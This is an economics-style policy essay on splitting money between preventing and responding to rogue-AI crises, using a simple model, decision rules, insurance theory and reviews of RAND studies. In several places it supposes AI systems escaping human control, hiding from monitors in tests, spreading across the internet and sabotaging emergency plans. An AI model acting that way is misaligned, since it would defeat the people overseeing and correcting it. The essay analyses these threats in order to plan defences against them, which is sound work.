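| Chance that the crisis is fast (q) | Best spending on response | Best spending on prevention | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
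| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 4.0% |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 7.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 8.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 9.95 | 9.1% |
| 10/11 or more | 0 | 10 | 9.1% |

Spending everything on prevention leaves 9.1 percent of the risk, whatever the value of q. Spending on response therefore makes a large difference if most crises are slow and almost none if most are fast.

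Response gets a smaller share of the budget as q rises because it can reduce only the risk from slow crises, which is then a smaller part of the total. That part shrinks further as response succeeds. When q is 0.5, slow crises start as half of the risk, but after 1.6 units of response they are only 28 percent of what remains.

Response still gets a share of the budget for most values of q, because the first money spent on response cuts the risk more than the last money spent on prevention. Suppose the planner has put all 10 units into prevention. The easy gains there are gone, so a little more money would cut the risk at a rate of one eleventh, or about 9 percent, per unit, while the first money spent on response would cut it at a rate of 1 − q per unit. Response should therefore get some money unless 1 − q is below one eleventh, that is, unless q is above 10/11.

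That cutoff rises with the budget. With a budget of 1 unit, response should get nothing once q reaches one half. With 100 units, the cutoff is 100/101. A world that spends little on the whole problem should therefore stop funding response at a much lower q than one that spends a lot.

The exact split hardly matters close to the cutoff. At q = 0.9, the best split beats prevention alone by about two thousandths of a percentage point. In the earlier example, where response could stop at most one crisis in ten, the best split put 0.24 units into response, because the first spending on response prevented many more crises per unit than it does here.

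The model also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Suppose a fast crisis would be ten times as harmful as a slow one, for instance because nobody would survive it. A planner who thinks the two are equally likely should then weight them ten to one, which is the same as setting q to 10/11, and spend nothing on response. If q is only 0.1, response should get about 1.5 units, instead of the 3.7 it would get if all crises were equally bad. Someone who agrees with MIRI that extinction should dominate the decision may spend very little on response even while expecting many slow crises.

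### Choosing without an agreed value of q

The table shows what to do for each value of q, but not which value to use. A planner can apply two well-known rules without choosing a value.

Planning for the worst case means choosing the split whose worst outcome is least bad. In this model, a fast crisis always leaves more risk than a slow one, so it is always the worst outcome. Only prevention helps in a fast crisis, so the whole budget goes to prevention.

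A split's regret is how far it falls short of the best split for the scenario that actually occurs. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the split whose largest regret is smallest. In a fast crisis the best split is all prevention, which leaves 9.1 percent of the risk. In a slow one it is 5 and 5, which leaves 2.8 percent. Spending more on response raises the regret in a fast crisis and lowers it in a slow one, so the largest regret is smallest where the two are equal, at y = 1.5.

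| How the planner chooses | Response | Risk left if fast | Risk left if slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0 | 6.3 points |
| Minimax regret | 1.5 | 10.5% | 4.2% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Expected value with q = 0.5 | 1.6 | 10.6% | 4.1% | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Expected value with q = 0.1 | 3.7 | 13.8% | 2.9% | 4.7 points | 0.1 points |
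| Expected value with q = 0 | 5 | 16.7% | 2.8% | 7.6 points | 0 |

Worst-case planning means accepting a regret of 6.3 points in a slow crisis to avoid a regret of 1.4 points in a fast one, so it is less cautious than it looks. The choice would be the same even if the chance of a fast crisis were one in a million. The result also depends heavily on who lists the scenarios, because adding one hopeless scenario can decide the whole budget.

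Minimax regret also ignores the odds. A planner with excellent evidence that 95 percent of crises would be slow would still get the answer 1.5. Adding an option that nobody would choose can even change the answer. Suppose a new scheme removes all the risk from slow crises but leaves half of it in fast ones. Its regret in a fast crisis would be 41 points, too high for it to be chosen under the rule. But its availability increases the regret of every other split in a slow crisis, which raises the recommended spending on response from 1.5 to 2.9. For that reason, I would not let the rule settle a budget alone, though it's a useful check on a planner who is sure about q.

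### If prevention works less well in a fast crisis

So far the model has assumed that prevention works equally well in both scenarios. This may overstate its effect in a fast crisis, which would probably come from a very capable system that would also be the best at passing safety tests. In the model, weaker prevention is not always a reason to spend more on response. The table below keeps q at 0.5 and changes only how much each unit of prevention counts in a fast crisis.

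| Value of a unit of prevention in a fast crisis, compared with a slow one | Best spending on response |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.6 |
| Half | 1.2 |
| A tenth | 0.7 |
| A hundredth | 1.9 |
| Nothing | 5 |

When prevention is half as effective against fast crises, those crises make up more of the remaining risk, and prevention is still the only thing that reduces them, so the planner should spend more on it. The planner should keep spending more as prevention gets weaker, until even a large budget would barely reduce the risk from fast crises. Past that point, the money does more good against slow crises. If prevention does nothing against fast crises, the planner should ignore them and split the budget equally between prevention and response.

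As prevention becomes less effective, minimax regret also gives response less at first (1.2 instead of 1.5 when prevention is half as effective), and worst-case planning still gives response nothing. So anyone who argues for response because prevention would fail against the most dangerous systems has to show that prevention would fail almost completely.

### When the experts disagree

*Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (2015) ranked climate policies under several decision rules, which reflect different attitudes to uncertainty. It found that these attitudes mattered as much as the discount rate, which sets how much future harm counts today.

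One such attitude is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds, beyond the ordinary dislike of risk. *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion* (Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, 2017) models a planner who can pay to cut emissions and so lower the chance of a catastrophe, when experts disagree about that chance. An ordinary planner averages the experts' probabilities, while an ambiguity-averse planner gives extra weight to the pessimists.

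Under one standard form of ambiguity aversion, the planner cuts emissions more than an ordinary planner would if the cuts bring the experts' estimates closer together, and less if they drive the estimates apart. Berger and colleagues checked which applies using interviews in which 11 climate scientists had estimated the chance that a major Atlantic current would collapse. At 4°C of warming, three put it at 40 percent or more, while three others put it at zero. The estimates spread out as the temperature rose, so cutting emissions narrows the disagreement, and the planner should cut more.

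The same test can be applied to the two-scenario model, with one expert certain that AI crises are fast and another certain that they are slow. If all the money goes to prevention, both expect 9.1 percent of the risk to remain. If half goes to response, the first expects 16.7 percent to remain and the second expects 2.8 percent. Spending on response widens their disagreement, so an ambiguity-averse planner should spend less on it than a planner who averages their estimates.

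How much less the planner spends on response depends on how strong the aversion is. Suppose the planner trusts both experts equally but minimises the average of the squared risk, which penalises the worse outcome more heavily. The best amount to spend on response is then exactly 1 unit instead of 1.6. As the aversion gets stronger, the best amount approaches zero, which is the worst-case choice.

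This result depends on both experts being equally confident in prevention. If they disagreed mainly about whether development limits work, more prevention could widen the gap between them, and ambiguity aversion could favour response. The climate model is also an imperfect guide because Berger and colleagues left out adaptation, the nearest climate equivalent of response. They saw little scope for adapting to a catastrophe, but said that including adaptation would strengthen their results.

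### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on numbers like q at all. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe two sound ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Car insurers can count similar past accidents. Astronomers can combine counts of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones occur. AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no reliable theory, so they regard estimates of its probability as guesses.

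In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters with strong records on other questions put it close to zero. These figures differ at least a hundredfold, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

A good forecasting record also can't show whom to trust about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Under one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better.

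These estimates concern the total risk, which again doesn't affect the best split. But the objection also applies to q, because there is no record of AI takeovers from which to count the fast ones, and no accepted theory predicts how long one would take.

This distrust of numbers is one reason why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are robust to mistaken assumptions. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also argues that it is illegitimate for a liberal state to restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. A licensing law therefore needs a stronger justification than a grant for better defences, whatever the value of q. This argument would favour many response measures over many preventive ones, but not the power to shut down someone's data centre, which also restricts freedom.

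They also doubt that compromise is safe, because a measure that helps in one future can do damage in another. The two-scenario model leaves out this damage, so money spent on the wrong side is only wasted.

Others think this scepticism goes too far. A reader commented on the 2024 essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should also work if the risk is high. Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and disclosed this.

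A more basic reply is that a planner who refuses to name a probability still has to divide the money, and any division implies some weighting of the scenarios. In the two-scenario model, the value of q that would justify a given split is

q = (10 − 2y) / (11 + y²).

A planner who gives response 1 unit in 10 acts as if two in three crises would be fast, while one who gives it 3 units acts as if one in five would be. Minimax regret is supposed to use no probabilities, but it leads to the same split as assuming a 0.53 probability that a crisis is fast. Berger and colleagues show that an ambiguity-averse planner also acts as if maximising expected value, but with a more pessimistic probability.

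The implied q is useful as a check on a budget, though it isn't necessarily anyone's belief and different curves would give a different figure. If officials say that the speed of a crisis is unknowable and then spend a tenth of the budget on response, they should be able to explain why two-to-one odds are a sensible basis for that choice.

Searching for robust policies removes the need to weight the scenarios only when a measure helps in all of them, as protecting whistleblowers does. This approach doesn't show which of two useful measures to fund when there is money for only one.

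The planner doesn't need a precise estimate of q. For any q between 0.25 and 0.75, spending 1.5 units on response leaves the risk at most about 6 percent higher than the best split would. A forecast may therefore be good enough for dividing a budget even if it is far too rough to show whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### Gan's models of safety commitments

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies minimax regret to a related problem in much more detail. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. The model covers the takeoff from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project,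 not from measurements, and also tests a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

A regulator must decide how the company divides its budget before knowing how well safety research works. Gan lists 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is weak or its lessons don't carry over to stronger models. In others, safety research also speeds up capability research, or danger continues after the takeoff. The regulator chooses the rule that keeps the chance of catastrophe close to what a fully informed regulator could achieve with a rule of the same kind in all 13 cases.

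In the main case, customers can give up 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have received during the takeoff. The chosen rule raises safety research from 5 to 14.5 percent of computing power, taking all of the added computing power from customers. The regulator's regret over this choice is at most 0.15 percentage points in the ten possibilities where safety work doesn't speed up capability research, but it reaches 5.9 points where safety work does speed up that research.

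It would be most useful to learn whether safety work speeds up capability research, because that would reduce the largest regret to zero. Learning whether safety research is weak would leave that regret at 5.9 points and barely change what the regulator does. A small regret can still come with a large risk. If the danger continues at full strength after the takeoff, the chosen rule leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, but even the informed regulator could do no better.

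Gan also compares the 18-month takeoff with a 36-month one, adjusting the model so that full speed still carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that concentrates safety research early in the takeoff reduces that chance to 51 percent in the shorter takeoff and 25 percent in the longer one, because safety research has twice as long to build up. The longer takeoff hardly changes the answer to Gan's main question, which is whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on agreements between countries, also repeats its main results for a 36-month takeoff.

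None of these models includes a response to rogue AI. In all of them, losing control is a permanent catastrophe, with no chance to detect, contain or recover from it. A longer takeoff therefore helps only by giving safety research more time, and the models can't be used to decide how to divide money between prevention and response. For that, they would have to include a probability of regaining control that depends on takeoff speed.

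Policy may affect the speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan finds that three competing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months, but that a common rule chosen in their joint interest would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent. If slower progress also made crises slower, prevention would lower q, and the two-scenario model would understate the value of prevention because it holds q fixed. The model would also leave out that successful prevention can make response more useful for the crises that remain.

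### What to buy first

A planner doesn't have to spend the whole budget at once. If q is 0.5 and the planner could learn, before committing the money, whether the crisis will be fast, the expected risk would fall from 7.4 to 5.9 percent. Getting the same reduction without that knowledge would take about 2.2 more units of money, so good evidence could be worth more than a fifth of the original budget.

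The planner can spend five units on prevention immediately, because both scenarios call for at least that much, and hold back the other five. The reserve then goes to response if the crisis turns out to be slow, or to prevention if it turns out to be fast.

This works only if the reserve is still useful when the evidence arrives. If response money spent late does half as much good as money spent early, waiting still helps, and the expected risk is 6.9 percent. If it does only a quarter as much, waiting gains nothing, and the planner should buy 1.6 units of response at the start. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the evidence is conclusive, that late prevention works as well as early prevention, and that no crisis comes first.

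The planner should therefore begin with whatever takes longest to build. A law on who may order a shutdown can take years to pass but costs little. Experienced investigators also take years to train. Extra cloud monitoring or spare equipment can wait longer, because a government can buy them within months. If the planner buys the equipment first and delays the law, an emergency team may have the equipment it needs but lack permission to act.

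It also makes sense to favour resources that can serve both prevention and response, such as the specialists and the register of computing clusters. A hardware lock built for one kind of robot has no such second use, so justifying it requires more confidence in a specific account of how the harm would come about.

Gan's results give a further reason to start early. With a constant share of computing power for safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 58 percent. Using a larger share at the start and a smaller one later reduces it to 51 percent, with the same loss to customers. The best rule found starts by giving safety research more than a third of computing power and returns to the usual 5 percent halfway through the gain in capability. Knowledge gained early gives protection at every later stage, and customers lose less by giving up computing power early than by giving it up later.

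*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another of Gan's papers, examines the opposite argument, that research may be more productive if done later, on stronger models. But waiting leaves no protection against earlier dangers. In the paper's scenario, a regulator promises both a monthly limit on risk and a delay of no more than a year. Meeting the limit takes at least 17 months of safety research, even with all the company's computing power. The whole takeoff may last only 30 months, so the company can't leave that research until the end.

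Customers lose less from keeping both promises when the regulator has better evidence of how productive safety research is. They lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service if the regulator can rule out only that safety research is very unproductive, but about 4 percent if evidence confirms the productivity that Gan assumes.

Planners can't count on companies to wait for that evidence. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race to build AI as capable as people is an exception to standard investment theory, which advises a firm to delay an irreversible step while its consequences are very uncertain. A company that holds back still suffers if its rival causes a catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision about when to move. Tan concludes that even a warning shot would not slow the race. If so, a planner who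 waits for one before funding response may have little time left to use the money.

Revising the plan is also hard. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest joint research by people with opposing views, and rules that require companies to report failures, to produce evidence that both sides would accept. Planners could also agree in advance how each result would change the budget. For example, if monitors repeatedly missed test agents told to hide, the planner might raise q from 0.5 to 0.75. The best spending on response would then fall from 1.6 units to 0.7, and the reserve would go to prevention. If the monitors caught nearly all of the agents and q fell to 0.25, response would get another 1.1 units.

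## What response capacity is worth as insurance

A government pays for emergency staff and equipment every year and may never use them, much as a homeowner insures a house that never burns down. The economists Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished two things people can do about a risk besides buying insurance. They can lower the chance of a loss, as a burglar alarm does, which is called self-protection, or reduce the size of the loss if it happens, as a sprinkler does in a fire, which is called self-insurance.

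Prevention is mostly self-protection, and readiness is mostly self-insurance. *Risk and Nonindigenous Species Management* (Finnoff, Shogren and colleagues, 2005) makes the same distinction for invasive species. Keeping mussels out of a lake is self-protection, and killing those that have settled there is self-insurance. Economists' terms can be misleading, because *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues) uses "prevention" for both.

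The fit is poor in some places. Shutting down an escaped AI before it does any damage counts as self-protection, and so would deterring it from escaping, which Gruetzemacher hopes readiness might do. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, face the same difficulty in medicine, where some preventive measures reduce both the chance of an illness and its severity. The comparison with an ordinary insurance policy is even weaker. An insurer collects from many people and pays the few who have a loss, but nobody outside a global catastrophe could pay the victims, so readiness is valuable only for the damage it avoids.

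### A response that works half the time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year brings a 5 percent chance of an AI incident that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion a year. Suppose also that a response works half the time, and cuts the loss by 30 percent when it does. Being able to respond then reduces the expected loss by 15 percent, or $7.5 billion a year. A government that cared only about average losses should pay up to that amount each year for it.

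If prevention halves the chance of an incident, the value of the same response falls to $3.75 billion a year. A response programme that costs $5 billion a year is no longer worth buying, because it pays for itself only when the chance is above 3.3 percent. Readiness also makes prevention less valuable. Halving the chance saves $25 billion a year without a response, but $21.25 billion with one, because the response lowers the average cost of an incident to $850 billion. Ehrlich and Yin derive the general result that, for a given amount of market insurance, self-protection and self-insurance are substitutes, so a person who does more of one should do less of the other.

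The response in this example still removes 15 percent of the expected loss after prevention has improved. This is consistent with the three-layer model, in which halving the chance that response fails halves the risk however good prevention is. Dividing a fixed budget depends on that percentage, while deciding how large the budget should be depends on the dollar value, which shrinks as prevention succeeds.

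Prevention and response can also be what Finnoff and colleagues call complements, where more of one makes the other more effective. For example, limits on computing power might slow an escaped AI enough for defenders to catch it. This effect would have to be large to outweigh the substitution. If prevention halved the number of incidents, the response would have to work every time, instead of half the time, to keep its value of $7.5 billion.

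### What caution implies

Most people are risk-averse, meaning that they would pay more than their average loss to avoid uncertainty. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that a more risk-averse planner spends more on self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, as readiness does, but not always on self-protection, which reduces the chance of a loss, as prevention does.

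*The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) gives an example that shows why. Someone with 200 units of wealth has a 65 percent chance of losing 100, and spending 30 on self-protection would lower that chance to 35 percent. For comparison, the last row below adds an invented self-insurance measure that also costs 30 and cuts the loss from 100 to 54.

| Choice | Wealth if there is no loss | Wealth if there is a loss |
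|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 200 (35% chance) | 100 (65% chance) |
| Self-protection | 170 (65% chance) | 70 (35% chance) |
| Self-insurance | 170 (35% chance) | 116 (65% chance) |

Average wealth is about 135 in every row. Self-insurance brings the two outcomes closer together, so any risk-averse person should prefer it to spending nothing. Self-protection makes the bad outcome less likely, but it lowers wealth by 30 in both outcomes and leaves them 100 apart. Anyone who suffers the bad outcome loses the 100 as well as the 30 spent trying to avoid that loss. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is the same as with no spending. In this example, the choice between self-protection and spending nothing therefore depends on downside risk aversion, a particular dislike of risk at the bottom of the range. People who have it turn self-protection down.

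The answer can change when a loss is unlikely. Peter reports a result by Jullien, Salanié and Salanié that greater risk aversion raises self-protection if the chance of a loss is small enough. Suppose that paying 5 units would lower the chance of losing 100 from 10 to 5 percent. Average wealth again stays the same, but the variance falls by almost half, and many cautious people would now pay. A yearly chance of 5 percent for an AI catastrophe is closer to this case. How small the chance must be depends on the preferences of the people being compared. Someone who cared only about the worst outcome would refuse at any probability, because paying and still suffering the loss would leave them with 95 instead of 100.

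Worst-case planning led to the opposite choice in the two-scenario model, where the planner put the whole budget into prevention. The worst case in that model was a fast crisis, which might still be averted, and the planner had to spend the money on either prevention or response. Here the worst case is that the loss has already happened, and the buyer could have kept the money instead of spending it.

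For AI policy this effect is probably small. A $5 billion prevention programme would make a $1 trillion disaster only half a percent more costly, which is little reason to spend less on prevention. Another result, from Ehrlich and Yin, may matter more. They show that when risk-averse people divide their spending optimally, the last dollar spent on self-protection reduces the expected loss by more than the last dollar spent on self-insurance. People accept the lower return on self-insurance because it also narrows the range of outcomes. A cautious planner might therefore spend another $1 billion on readiness that cut the expected loss by only 1.5 percent, even if the last $1 billion of prevention cut it by 2 percent. Both results assume that the self-insurance works.

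### When the insurance may fail

The response in the $7.5 billion example often doesn't work. If it costs $5 billion a year, the possible results are:

| What happens in a year | Chance | Loss without readiness | Loss with readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 95% | $0 | $5 billion |
| An incident, and the response works | 2.5% | $1,000 billion | $705 billion |
| An incident, and the response fails | 2.5% | $1,000 billion | $1,005 billion |

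Readiness lowers the average loss but leaves the buyer worse off in the worst case. Briys, Schlesinger and Schulenburg found, according to Peter, that self-protection's link with risk aversion is even harder to predict when the protection may not work as intended. Unreliability causes the same problem for self-insurance. For a fee, the response in the table now lowers the chance of the full loss from 5 to 2.5 percent, rather than making the worst outcome milder. Self-protection works the same way, so greater caution no longer clearly favours buying the response.

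The extra $5 billion is small compared with a loss of $1 trillion, but a failed response could do far more than $5 billion of harm. A botched shutdown might cut off hospitals and leave the AI running. If each failed attempt added $300 billion of damage, this would cancel out all the savings from successful attempts.

The value of a response also depends on which incidents it fails in. Suppose half of all incidents would cost $200 billion and the other half $1.8 trillion, keeping the average at $1 trillion. If the response works only in the smaller ones, it is worth $1.5 billion a year instead of $7.5 billion, though it succeeds just as often. Responses to AI incidents are likely to follow this pattern, because a system capable enough to do the most damage would also be the hardest to contain. A government that judged its emergency team by how many incidents it had stopped could overestimate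 the team's value several times over.

### Cautious managers and zebra mussels

Cautious managers may favor response even when prevention would do more good. *Take a risk* (Finnoff, Shogren and colleagues, 2007) simulated the management of zebra mussels, which clog the cooling systems of power plants, in an imaginary lake in the American Midwest. Without prevention, the mussels had about an 8 percent chance of invading each year. The manager could pay to lower that chance or to kill mussels that had already arrived, and the power plant adapted to any remaining damage.

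More risk-averse managers spent less on prevention and more on control. Compared with risk neutrality, very mild risk aversion did not change the yearly probability of invasion, moderate risk aversion raised it by 40 percent, and strong risk aversion raised it by 115 percent. The direction of the result held when Finnoff and colleagues varied the main biological and cost assumptions from a tenth to three and a half times their original values, although the difference between managers disappeared where either prevention or control was too costly or too weak to use.

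Control attracted cautious managers because its benefits were more certain. It removes mussels that are already there, whereas money spent on prevention is wasted if the mussels would never have come, and may not keep them out if they do. Officials who deal with AI may likewise prefer response to prevention, because a minister can visit a trained emergency team but cannot point to a disaster that a licensing rule averted.

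Cautious managers relied more on control in the lake because it was the surer tool. Against a capable AI, response may well be less certain than prevention, and the same reasoning would then push a cautious planner towards prevention. So the finding doesn't show that caution should lead to more response against rogue AI. When the mussels multiplied faster, damage became more certain, even cautious managers spent more on prevention, and the gap between them and less cautious managers narrowed. Software that copies itself within hours would multiply far faster than the mussels did.

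Finnoff and colleagues conclude that caution can backfire, since welfare was lower under the risk-averse managers. This is partly because they treat a risk-neutral manager's choices as best for society, so any departure from those choices counts as a loss. A public as risk-averse as its managers might not see it as one. The higher rate of invasion under those managers does not depend on how welfare is measured.

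### Insurance that nobody survives to collect

Insurance is useful because it makes resources available when people need them most. Food stores and backup power are worth nothing in a crisis that kills everyone, because nobody is left to use them. Multiplying the chance of extinction by an enormous figure for the damage would wrongly give them a high value, since they could prevent none of that damage.

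This is a strong argument against relying on recovery, but not against containment, which counts as self-protection when the loss is extinction.

Extinction also removes the reason a cautious person might decline self-protection, which is that the money spent could make a bad outcome worse. Peter describes a model by Liu and colleagues in which people pay only if their effort succeeds, as with a lawyer who charges only for winning. Spending against extinction works the same way, because if it failed nobody would be left to miss the money. In the model, a more risk-averse person never spends less on self-protection, and usually spends more.

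So two equally cautious planners can disagree about the budget because they have different disasters in mind. A planner worried about a disaster that people would survive has reason to favour readiness, provided that the response is reliable. If the worry is extinction, caution favours whatever makes it less likely, including any containment that works.

### What a last-resort response could buy

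The $7.5 billion example assumes that a useful response exists. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examines what could be done about an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens humanity and the survival of the US government. The paper covers only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. This excludes local steps, such as cutting power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter the AI or bargain with it.

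| Option | Side damage | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse could disable electronics on the ground | Widespread damage to power, communications and computing; other nuclear powers might retaliate | Buildings shield the equipment inside them, and nobody can know the real effect without trying it |
| Shutting down the internet | Disruption of finance, public safety, traffic control and military operations | Many organisations in many countries control the network, and a capable AI might find other routes |
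| AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or hunt it down and delete it | Less damage to infrastructure, but people could lose control of the tools too | The tools are speculative, and limits that keep them under control might make them too weak |

The pulse would be the most destructive option. Vermeer estimates that strong effects over a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. These would look like a first strike to other governments unless they had received a convincing explanation in advance. The AI might also recover before people did, for instance if it had shielded robots or backup copies, and people would then have wrecked the equipment they needed to fight it.

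An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. Someone would still have to remove it from every infected machine, and organise that work without the internet. Disabling the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses would quickly confuse people, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the whole network would be impossible in the time available, though cutting the busiest links could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate.

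Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work. Defenders could give a program that hunts the rogue AI whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power one machine at a time. But a program independent enough to win might go rogue itself. A built-in off switch would help people stop it afterwards, but the rogue AI it was hunting could exploit the switch too.

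The paper concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread globally, which makes prevention paramount. This is good evidence against relying on a last resort, but weaker evidence against readiness in general, because the analysis leaves out most of the early, local measures that a prepared government would try first. It also assumes that the United States has to act alone and in a hurry, which preparation is meant to avoid. Vermeer notes that governments that had coordinated before the crisis would have other options, such as rapid local and national responses in many countries at once. The paper also does not compare ways of preventing the crisis, so it gives no estimate of what more money for prevention would achieve.

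The value of a response should be counted net of the side damage it causes. In the running example, suppose that every use of the response costs society $100 billion, whether it works or not. The response's value then falls from $7.5 billion to $2.5 billion a year. If officials also used it on a false alarm once every 20 years on average, the false alarms would cost another $5 billion a year. The response's value would then be −$2.5 billion a year, and society would be better off without it. Backup systems that halved the side damage would raise the value back to $2.5 billion, so the backups would be worth $5 billion a year. Better ways to confirm that an AI has really escaped could be worth as much, because they would prevent the false alarms.

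### What has to exist before the crisis

Officials who have rehearsed a rogue AI crisis seem to favour preparing in advance over avoiding the yearly cost and spending whatever it takes once a crisis begins. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants acted as the president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted a response plan, and the capabilities to carry it out, before such a crisis began.

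Waiting until a pandemic starts to build vaccine factories can cost more than it saves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pandemic costs the world $500 billion a month until a vaccine is widely available. Developing the vaccine takes 6 months, and building enough factories takes 18. If construction starts when the pandemic does, the doses arrive after 18 months, rather than the 6 it would take with factories already built. Having the factories ready therefore saves a year of losses, or $6 trillion. With a 2 percent chance of a pandemic each year, they are worth $120 billion a year, so paying $10 billion a year for them would be a bargain.

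Once the pandemic has started, governments would pay far more than the price of the factories to have them immediately, but no amount of money could recover the year lost by not building them earlier. Building early would be worthwhile even if the odds of a pandemic had been greatly overestimated. If the chance were only 0.2 percent a year, the factories would still be worth $12 billion, slightly more than they cost.

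Like the factories, trained investigators and a law on who may order a shutdown can take years to put in place. Officials also need a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the network they may have to switch off. If the response window is a few weeks, capacity that takes a year to build helps only if it already exists. Other preparations cost very little, such as testing an AI model that can analyse an attack, which Hugging Face now advises.

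The comparison with pandemics is too favourable to AI response in two ways. Historians can estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic by counting past ones, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Unlike a virus, a rogue AI might also sabotage the response by reading the emergency plans, breaking into the team's computers or imitating the officials who give the orders. Some of the capacity a government paid for might therefore be missing when it was needed, which is another reason to expect the response to be unreliable.

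Everyday use can make response capacity cheaper and more dependable. Factories that make seasonal flu vaccines in ordinary years cover part of their own cost and keep their staff in practice. A team that prepares for rogue AI could likewise spend most of its time on ordinary cyberattacks. If that work were worth $3 billion of the $5 billion that readiness costs each year, the programme would break even at a 1.3 percent yearly chance of a crisis instead of 3.3 percent. A hunting program built only to fight a rogue AI would have no everyday use, and nobody could be sure it worked until the crisis came.

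## Where effort goes now and which side is short of it

An extra dollar usually does the most good where people have spent the least, because the easy improvements there haven't been made yet. Advocates of prevention and advocates of response each say that less has been spent on their own side.

Gruetzemacher writes that researchers have worked extensively on alignment and prevention, but very little on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. MIRI complains that companies remain free to build superintelligence. Both can be right, because prevention may have plenty of papers and testers while no law stops a company from training a system that its own staff consider dangerous.

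*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic case for preparing to respond to rogue AI. If damaging AI incidents become permanent, a country's gain from AI will depend on how much is left after it has paid for them.

### What reviewers found missing in emergency plans

A July 2025 RAND review by Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Detection depended on developers testing and monitoring their own models, and outside evaluators checked little of that work. The review also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

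OpenAI has since adopted the 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious work, so that finding is now partly out of date. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. These measures apply inside a single company and do not cover when the company should call the government or how the government would respond.

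Definitions of a catastrophe are easier to find. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, consistent with a California law and the top tier of China's disaster relief plan. Officials need a much earlier trigger for action, because containment works best before the damage is done.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Under the centre's proposals, as summarised in Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, ministers would have the legal authority to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models during an emergency. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. The centre hoped to see these powers in a British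 AI bill. But the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so the government is likely to remain without these powers for some time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found resilience measures uneven and largely untested. That makes it hard to say how much more effort response preparation needs, because untested measures may work better than critics fear or fail as soon as they are used.

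### What companies plan for "the day after"

AI companies plan for a disaster, but much of the planning is about the political consequences. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. The executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expect a major event within six to twelve months.

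The executives assume that Democrats in Congress would then move quickly to shut AI down. They prepare partly by testing worst-case scenarios but mainly by educating members of Congress. They see no chance of regulation passing now and want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe.

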